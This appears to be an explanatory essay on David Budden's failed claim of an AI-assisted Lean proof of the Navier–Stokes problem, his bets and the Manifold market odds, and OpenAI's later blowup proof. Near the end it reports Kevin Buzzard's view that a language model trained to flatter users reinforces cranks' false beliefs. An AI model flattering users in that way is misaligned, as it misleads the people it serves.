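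This first file was probably called `ns-lite.lean`, a name that appears in comments written by about 23 December on *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim*. Glazer mentioned it there as a case in which critics had looked no further than its use of an axiom, and Rute likewise associated `native_decide` with Budden's first code. Glazer wrote that everyone agreed the file was invalid, but that as far as he could tell nobody had checked whether its theorem was the right one.

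Another commenter then looked at the file's definition of a solution. The functions for various physical quantities each took one real number and returned one, which is not enough to describe a velocity in three-dimensional space.

It is hard to see how functions of that kind could express the Navier–Stokes problem. If the single input is a position along a line, incompressibility forces the velocity to be the same everywhere, so no gradient can steepen. If the input is time, the functions could record totals such as the fluid's energy, but nobody can write the equations of motion in terms of totals alone. Any connection with a real flow would then have to be assumed. This was a much worse fault than the failed inequality, because Budden could have fixed every error Lean reported without proving anything about fluids in three dimensions.

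### The file that compiled

By 2 January Budden had posted a file that did compile. Rute gave some of the credit to Glazer, who had coached Budden, and thought Budden had by then learned to use Lean correctly. But Olšák wrote in Freeman's thread that even Budden said the file contained only some basic results. Olšák did not know enough about differential equations to tell how meaningful these results were or how hard they were to formalise. Rute called the file "quite incomplete".

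Rute also thought that it used the sup norm where Budden meant the L² norm. A norm measures size, in this case probably the size of a single velocity vector. For the velocity (3, 4, 0), the L² norm is the ordinary length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, which is the fluid's speed. The sup norm is the largest component, 4. Mathlib uses the sup norm for plain triples of numbers and the ordinary length for a separate type called `EuclideanSpace`, so this is an easy mistake for a beginner. The two norms of a three-dimensional vector never differ by more than a factor of √3, so the mix-up wouldn't invalidate a proof that the speed stays finite. It would still make a calculation of kinetic energy wrong, because that needs the square of the true speed.

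The screenshot came next and showed many errors that Budden was still trying to fix. Rute concluded that Budden "never had anything remotely resembling a working Lean proof" and that his public statements had been ambitious promises. Rute inferred this mostly from Budden's remarks about writing all the code at the last minute, but also from the code's simplicity.

Rute's conclusion covers only the Lean code. Budden could have had a written argument that he was struggling to translate into Lean, and the equations he had produced with ChatGPT might have been part of it. But nobody who followed the affair on the forum mentioned a complete written proof.

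### Budden's explanations

Budden blamed the software, and according to Rute, one of his main complaints was that the version of Lean on his computer didn't match the one in the web editor. Both version numbers began with 4, and under a common numbering convention, versions that share the first number should work together. Eric Wieser said in Freeman's thread that, as far as he knew, Lean does not explicitly claim to follow that convention. He guessed from the errors Budden was getting that the cause was a change, made more than one release earlier, in how Mathlib handles vectors and their norms.

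The version conflict was probably real, and other Lean users know the problem well, but Budden could have avoided most of it. Glazer had encouraged him to make his code work in the web editor, where anyone could check it. Budden could also have published a whole project, with a configuration file so that others could reproduce his setup. Rute said that Budden posted single files instead and was never open about which version he had or how he had installed it. A version conflict also could not explain why the one file that compiled was incomplete.

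On 5 January Wieser quoted a message in which Budden swore at Lean, said he would try to finish, and added, "I'm fighting an uphill battle with mathlib, not with LLMs". Wieser took this to mean that Budden found it too hard to get away with writing nonsense in Lean. Olšák was kinder and agreed that Lean is far less convenient than computer algebra systems for differential equations, but he would have expected an AI capable of solving a Millennium problem to handle that too.

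### Did a paper reach arXiv by 31 December?

There is no sign that a paper appeared on arXiv. On 3 January Kevin Buzzard referred in Freeman's thread to a "non-existing arxiv paper". Timothy Chow and Olšák argued about arXiv's moderators, but neither mentioned a submission by Budden.

Budden is unlikely to have submitted a paper on the last day that the moderators then held back or rejected. He had publicised a screenshot of error messages and even announced that he had shared a file with Glazer. With $10,000 at stake, he had a strong reason to announce a submission too.

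Budden's message in early January came after the deadline for his bets with Marcus Hutter and Isaac King, so even a flawless proof would have been too late. The Manifold question, which used play money, allowed him until the end of January to publish a complete Lean proof, but it did not extend the deadline for those bets. No complete proof is known from January either.

### Was the bet paid?

There is no known public statement by Budden, Hutter or King about the outcome, so it is unknown whether Budden conceded, disputed the result or negotiated an extension, and whether he paid anyone. He said he intended to finish the proof after the deadline, which would be equally consistent with an extension or with his having accepted the loss and still wanting to show that he had been right.

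The messages in Freeman's thread stop on 5 January, and nobody there reported a payment or a refusal to pay. This is weak evidence either way, because the deadline had passed only days before and a private transfer would leave no public record. It is also unknown whether a third party held the stakes in advance, which would have made payment nearly automatic.

On 3 January, discussing his idea of a $1 million bet, Chow wrote that he could probably find someone to put the other side's money in escrow if Budden was willing to raise the stakes and was serious about paying when he lost. He thought Budden would get publicity and help with Lean in return, and that the money could support work on standards for Lean proofs. But he added that the more he read, the less confident he was that Budden had $1 million to spare. That sum is a hundred times the documented stake, so Chow's doubt is not evidence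 that Budden could not or would not pay $10,000.

The outcome of any separate bet with Hutter or King is harder to judge because its terms are unknown. Budden lost it at the same time if it had the same deadline, but he could in theory still win it if it had none. Nobody is known to have earned the $10,000 reward or received the $1,000 charitable donation that Wieser had mentioned. Budden appears to have lost $10,000 of the reported $45,000 total under the known terms, but no payment is documented.

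*Manifold Creator*, a listing of Manifold questions, marks the question about Budden's proof as resolved, with 106 traders. Under the question's rules, if Budden lost the bet, the creator would pick the option that best described how his Lean proof had failed. The creator therefore probably considered the bet lost, but was not known to be a party to it and may not have known whether anyone paid. The listing also shows $58K for the question, which is play money and unrelated to the $45,000.

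### OpenAI's proof of breakdown

On 8 September 2026, a little over eight months after Budden's deadline, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), AI agents running on an unreleased model found the proof about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. OpenAI had assigned some groups of agents to prove regularity and others to prove breakdown, and the successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and verify it. Budden had said he was stuck at this stage.

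According to Quanta Magazine, the agents' work relied heavily on a strategy of the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had built singularities by combining infinitely many layers of flow. But Clay requires a smooth force, and the one that drove their combined flow was not smooth.

The theorem in OpenAI's paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, starts with a fluid at rest. For every viscosity, some smooth force drives this fluid to unbounded speed as the time t approaches 1, while its kinetic energy stays bounded and the flow stays within a fixed, bounded region. Statement (C) follows by contradiction. Suppose a smooth solution with the same start and force existed for all time with bounded energy. It would have to match OpenAI's flow up to t = 1, because two such solutions cannot differ. But a solution that is still smooth at t = 1 has a finite top speed in any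 bounded region, and OpenAI's flow does not. Because the flow stays within a bounded region, the construction also works in a periodic box, which gives (D).

The proof starts with a flow and derives the force from it. One can put the velocity and pressure of any incompressible flow into the equation of motion and define the force as whatever is left over, so that the equations hold automatically. But when the speed becomes infinite, this force normally does too, so OpenAI needed a flow in which the infinite parts cancel and leave a smooth remainder.

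The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches along its axis. Let τ = 1 − t be the time left before the singularity, and let h be a fixed number between 0 and 1/100. Up to constant factors, the core of the vortex has:

- radius τ^(1/2)
- height τ^(1/2 − h)
- top speed τ^(−1/2 − h)

The core's volume is proportional to its radius squared times its height, or τ^(3/2 − h). Multiplying this by the speed squared gives an energy of order τ^(1/2 − 3h), which shrinks to zero. When the remaining time falls by a factor of 100, the core becomes ten times narrower and the flow slightly more than ten times faster, but the energy in the core falls to about a ninth or a tenth.

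The core satisfies the main balance of forces, but it does not match the calmer fluid around it. In the ring where the two meet, the leftover force would become infinite. The proof fills this ring with small oscillating pulses, which grow by drawing energy from the surrounding flow. The momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force, and further corrections remove the rest. A tiny outside force must start each pulse, and the pulses become smaller and shorter as t approaches 1.

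The Clay Mathematics Institute issued a cautious welcome on 11 September, without naming OpenAI or announcing a prize. It said its rules also govern how it assigns credit, and promised updates. OpenAI has said it does not intend to claim the prize, but Clay itself chooses which solutions to examine, so OpenAI's statement does not decide who will get it. Charles Fefferman, who wrote Clay's official description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that he was thrilled, and called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

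### Why the proof could not win Budden's bet or refute (A)

OpenAI's proof was not Budden's and came out after 2025, so the bet would stay lost even if Clay awarded a prize for it.

If Budden claimed regularity in the sense of (A), the proof does not show that his claim was false either, because (A) concerns unforced flows and OpenAI's example depends on a force. Scientific American calls forcing an often-ignored part of Clay's problem. The fluid in OpenAI's example starts at rest, so without the force it would stay at rest forever, which is a smooth solution.

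*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* doesn't show what the fluid would do if the force were switched off just before t = 1. The velocity at that moment is smooth and could serve as a new starting flow, so (A) would be false if the flow still broke down without the force. But the construction uses the force right up to the singularity to start ever smaller pulses, and without new pulses the forces in the ring no longer cancel.

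OpenAI's agents did prove that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, can break down without any force. That result also leaves (A) open, because viscosity might smooth an unforced flow quickly enough to prevent a singularity.

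## What did the bets show about the claim?

Budden's willingness to risk $10,000 is some evidence that he believed his claim, but almost none that the claim was true. How much confidence the stake implies depends on the odds and on what else he stood to gain.

### The break-even probability

Someone who risks a sum S to win a sum T gains T with probability p and loses S with probability 1 − p. The average result is:

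pT − (1 − p)S

Budden's expected gain is positive only if p, his probability of winning, is greater than the break-even probability S/(S + T), where S is his stake and T is the takers' stake. The odds of his bet are undocumented. If both sides staked $10,000, the break-even probability was 10,000/20,000, or 50%. If the takers staked $35,000 against his $10,000, which would account for the reported total of $45,000, it was about 22%.

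At even stakes, a bettor who only wanted money would have needed more than 50% confidence in the mathematics, because Budden also had to write up the proof by 31 December and Clay had to recognise it. If he gave himself an 80% chance of being right and then a 60% chance of meeting the other conditions, his chance of winning was 48%, and the bet was slightly unfavourable. He would also have to pay a loss in January 2026 but could hardly collect a win before 2028. At 4% interest, $10,000 paid three years late is worth about $8,900, which raises the chance of winning he needed to break even from 50% to 53%.

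By accepting even stakes, the people who took Budden's bets showed only that they thought he was more likely to fail than to succeed.

Suppose a stranger gives Budden's claim one chance in 1,000 before hearing of the bet, and thinks that people with a correct proof are five times as likely to bet on it as people with a mistaken one. By Bayes' rule, news of the bet multiplies the odds by five, from 1:999 to 5:999, a probability of about 0.5%. To make the claim as likely as not, people with a correct proof would have to be 999 times as likely to bet as people with a mistaken one. These numbers are invented, but no plausible ratio comes near 999, since people with mistaken proofs are often just as sure of themselves.

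Betting is also a poor substitute for publishing. Bets are useful when nobody can know the answer yet, as with next year's temperatures. But someone who has a proof can post it, and experts can start checking it for errors the same day. The bet did set a deadline, because Budden had agreed to lose money if his proof was still unfinished on 1 January. Without a deadline, people can say for years that a proof is nearly finished.

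### The prices on Manifold

A few days after Budden posted his first Lean code, traders on *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* gave him a 2% chance of being right. The prices on 24 December 2025 were:

| Outcome | Price | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| No proof | 35% | No complete Lean proof that compiles by the end of January 2026 |
| Incomplete proof | 31% | The proof compiles but relies on `sorry`, an unproven axiom or missing lemmas |
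| Wrong problem | 24% | The proof compiles but its formal statement is trivial, already solved or otherwise not the intended one |
| Other error | 6% | Any failure that fits nowhere else |
| Lean bug | 3% | A bug in Lean itself makes the proof invalid |
| Correct | 2% | Mathematicians accept the solution, and Budden wins his bet |

The prices add up to 101% because of rounding. Only 18 people had traded by then, all with play money, so the prices are a rough guide to what a few people following the affair thought.

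If Budden had a 2% chance of winning, he would lose an average of $9,600 on an even $10,000 bet (0.02 × $10,000 − 0.98 × $10,000). Even if the takers had staked $35,000 against his $10,000, he would have lost $9,100 on average.

The traders may have thought the chance was even lower than 2%. Someone certain that Budden was wrong could earn only about two mana on a 98-mana bet, and few people tie up play money for weeks to earn so little. This hardly affects the calculation, because cutting the chance from 2% to zero adds only $400 to the average loss.

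The low price seems to reflect doubts about Budden's claim in particular, rather than a general belief that AI was far from solving the problem. In mid-December, traders on another Manifold question, *Serrano and Google DeepMind publish Navier-Stokes result by 2027?*, gave a 22% chance to a team of the mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano and Google DeepMind. The question's description cites a January 2025 prediction by Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, that a solution would come within a year to a year and a half. The two prices aren't directly comparable, because that team had another year and needed only the agreement of experts.

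At the end of October, before Budden's announcement, traders on *Which Millennium Prize problem will be solved in the year 2025* put the chance that anyone would solve Navier–Stokes with AI's help that year at 4%. After he had announced his claim, placed his bet and released his first code, they put his chance at 2%. We can't separate the effect of the stake from that of the code, which had already disappointed people, but the stake clearly did not convince the traders.

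### How the Manifold question ended

The split between the three most likely failures depended partly on the rules, which the creator was still clarifying on 23 December. A trader asked what would happen if a proof both used `native_decide` and stated the wrong problem. Elliot Glazer argued that the axiom should decide the outcome, because a computer can detect it. The creator at first preferred "wrong problem", reasoning that someone who proves the wrong statement has not attempted the real challenge.

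Glazer replied that once people find an axiom they usually stop reading, and nobody does the slow work of checking the statement. The creator partly agreed, and decided that "wrong problem" would still take priority if someone had shown that the statement was wrong, but that a proof with a known axiom and an unchecked statement would count as incomplete. A trader choosing between those two outcomes was therefore betting partly on how much effort others would put into reading Budden's code.

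The outcome the creator chose is undocumented. "No proof" fits the written rules best, since no complete proof is known. "Incomplete proof" is also defensible, because the creator had promised to judge the best version, and Budden's best file compiled.

### Publicity or sincere belief?

Budden's reasons for betting are undocumented. In Freeman's thread, Mirek Olšák reported a "common belief" that Budden was nowhere near a solution and was making bold claims to draw attention to his new startup. Olšák did not say who held this belief or give evidence of Budden's intentions.

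The explanation at least makes financial sense. If the attention is worth V dollars to the bettor whether he wins or loses, the break-even probability falls to (S − V)/(S + T). With $10,000 on each side and publicity worth $9,600, the break-even probability is 2%, so someone who agreed with the Manifold traders could have made the bet without expecting to lose money overall. If the publicity is worth more than $10,000, the bet pays even for someone who is certain to lose. A startup can easily spend that much on advertising, and the affair did attract the press. Kevin Buzzard was dismayed to hear from a journalist about it.

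But V can also be negative. A founder who fails in public may put off investors and customers, and Olšák thought Budden's rhetoric was lowering his credibility. Nobody has shown that the startup gained anything.

A wish for attention would not show that Budden was insincere. Someone with a correct proof could expect $1 million from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and winning a $10,000 bet would add only 1% to that. They would have little financial reason to bet, but might well do so to get people to read the proof.

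Sincere overconfidence would also explain the bet, even if Budden didn't want publicity. If he thought he had a 90% chance of winning, he would have expected to gain $8,000 on average from an even bet. His behaviour fits this explanation slightly better. He took coaching from Glazer, shared a file with him privately and said after the deadline that he still meant to finish. The short deadline also suggests he was sincere, since a person who expected to lose and wanted attention would have done better with a distant one. However, it is unknown who proposed the date, and a short deadline can attract attention too. Budden may have been both overconfident and seeking publicity.

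Some commentators, including the Learning Library speaker, alleged that AI had fed a delusion, but without clinical evidence.

### Wallace's bet with a flat-Earth believer

People have staked more than Budden did on beliefs that were plainly false. In 1870 John Hampden, who believed the Earth was flat, bet £500 (about £62,000 in 2024 money) that nobody could prove otherwise. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace took the bet.

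Wallace set up two markers at the same height above the water, about 5 km apart on a straight stretch of the Old Bedford River in Norfolk, and looked at them through a telescope. On a flat Earth, they would have lined up for an observer at that height. Because the Earth's surface curves about two metres below a level line over 5 km, the farther marker should look lower. It did, an independent referee agreed, and Wallace received the money.

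Hampden never accepted the result. He threatened Wallace for years and sued the man who had held the stakes. In 1876 an English court decided that the wager had no legal force and that Hampden could have his deposit back. Wallace later wrote that the affair had brought him fifteen years of worry and cost him several hundred pounds.

Wallace's bet with Hampden had a simple physical test, a referee and a stakeholder, which is more than anyone has documented for Budden's bets. The referee could decide who had won but could not make Hampden agree, and Wallace's winnings were not safe even after they were paid. The people who took Budden's bets were better off in one respect, because anyone can check whether a paper is on arXiv, whereas Hampden could dispute what a telescope showed. But courts in many places still refuse to enforce private bets, so unless a third party held the stakes, they probably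 had to trust Budden to pay, and there is no evidence that he failed to do so.

### Should mathematicians have engaged?

Wallace's experience supports those who wanted to leave Budden alone. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich wrote in Freeman's thread that he refused to discuss such claims on Twitter and ignored journalists who asked about them. He hoped the affair would go away by itself, though he wondered whether he was making a mistake. Buzzard thought the claim had failed within hours and that nothing since had mattered.

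Buzzard had given a more general reason a few days earlier, in reply to Rute's call for clearer guidance on Lean proofs. He thought cranks would not read such guidance, because they would believe a language model trained to flatter them.

Rute agreed that some people would never listen, but he thought other outsiders would. In his short career as a mathematician, he had twice seen complete outsiders prove theorems close to his own field. Mathematicians checked their proofs even though they were unreadable. Rute admitted that both theorems were fairly obscure, which made the claims easier to take seriously. Famous problems attract far more false claims, so reading every one would take much more work.

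Glazer tried to make proofs easy to check by proposing a separate file for every open problem. Anyone could then paste a claimed proof into Lean's web editor and see at once whether it compiled, changed the theorem or assumed extra axioms. He also imagined a website where a visitor could paste a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and receive either congratulations or the first error found. He wanted this for serious mathematicians too, since many don't know when Lean has really certified a proof. Rute sympathised, but worried that the plan was too tailored to people who cannot run Lean on their own computers.

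Glazer's approach partly worked with Budden, since Glazer's coaching led to a file that compiled. But by 5 January, Rute doubted anyone would still be willing to help Budden, given his behavior.

But if mathematicians stay silent, reporters may hear only from the person making the claim. Artie Khovanov, another member of the forum, suggested that influential mathematicians brief journalists bluntly but off the record. This would have addressed Kontorovich's worry without drawing anyone into a public argument, although readers could not have judged the criticism for themselves.

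The most useful work came from people who engaged with the formal statement rather than with Budden, and their corrections would have been worth making without the bets. When Tomas Skrivan suggested posting their disproof of LeanDojo's statement on the Manifold page, Olšák preferred to report the fault to LeanDojo because he saw little to contribute to "Budden's show".

### Chow's $1 million bet

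Timothy Chow wanted to use the publicity by proposing a $1 million bet that would be settled using Lean. The bet could have paid for work on standards for Lean proofs. He suggested Clay as the independent third party, though its rules would almost certainly have prevented it from taking part.

A stake of that size would have been a better test of the publicity explanation. If the attention were worth $9,600 to Budden, he would need a 2% chance of winning, instead of 50%, to break even on an even-money $10,000 bet, but he would still need a 49.5% chance on a $1 million bet. He would have had little reason to accept the larger bet unless he thought he would probably win. Accepting it would still not have shown that he was right, as Hampden's bet illustrates, and he might have refused only because he didn't have the money.

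Chow called the idea possibly "questionable ethically" without explaining why. One worry is that the people offering the bet would have been almost certain that Budden was wrong. At the Manifold price, he would have lost $960,000 on average, a ruinous sum for most people, and the plan would have raised money only if he lost. In the plan's defence, Budden was a company founder who had already chosen to bet in public, and he could have said no. That defence is reasonable for $10,000 but much weaker for a sum that could bankrupt him, especially if the other side believed he was badly misjudging his chances.

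The plan also had a conflict of interest. Lean users would have received the money if Budden lost, yet settling any dispute over the formal statement would have required their expertise. The two sides also could not have settled the bet fairly without agreed standards for Lean proofs, which Chow wanted the money to fund.

Nobody in the thread took up the proposal, and there is no sign that anyone put it to Budden.
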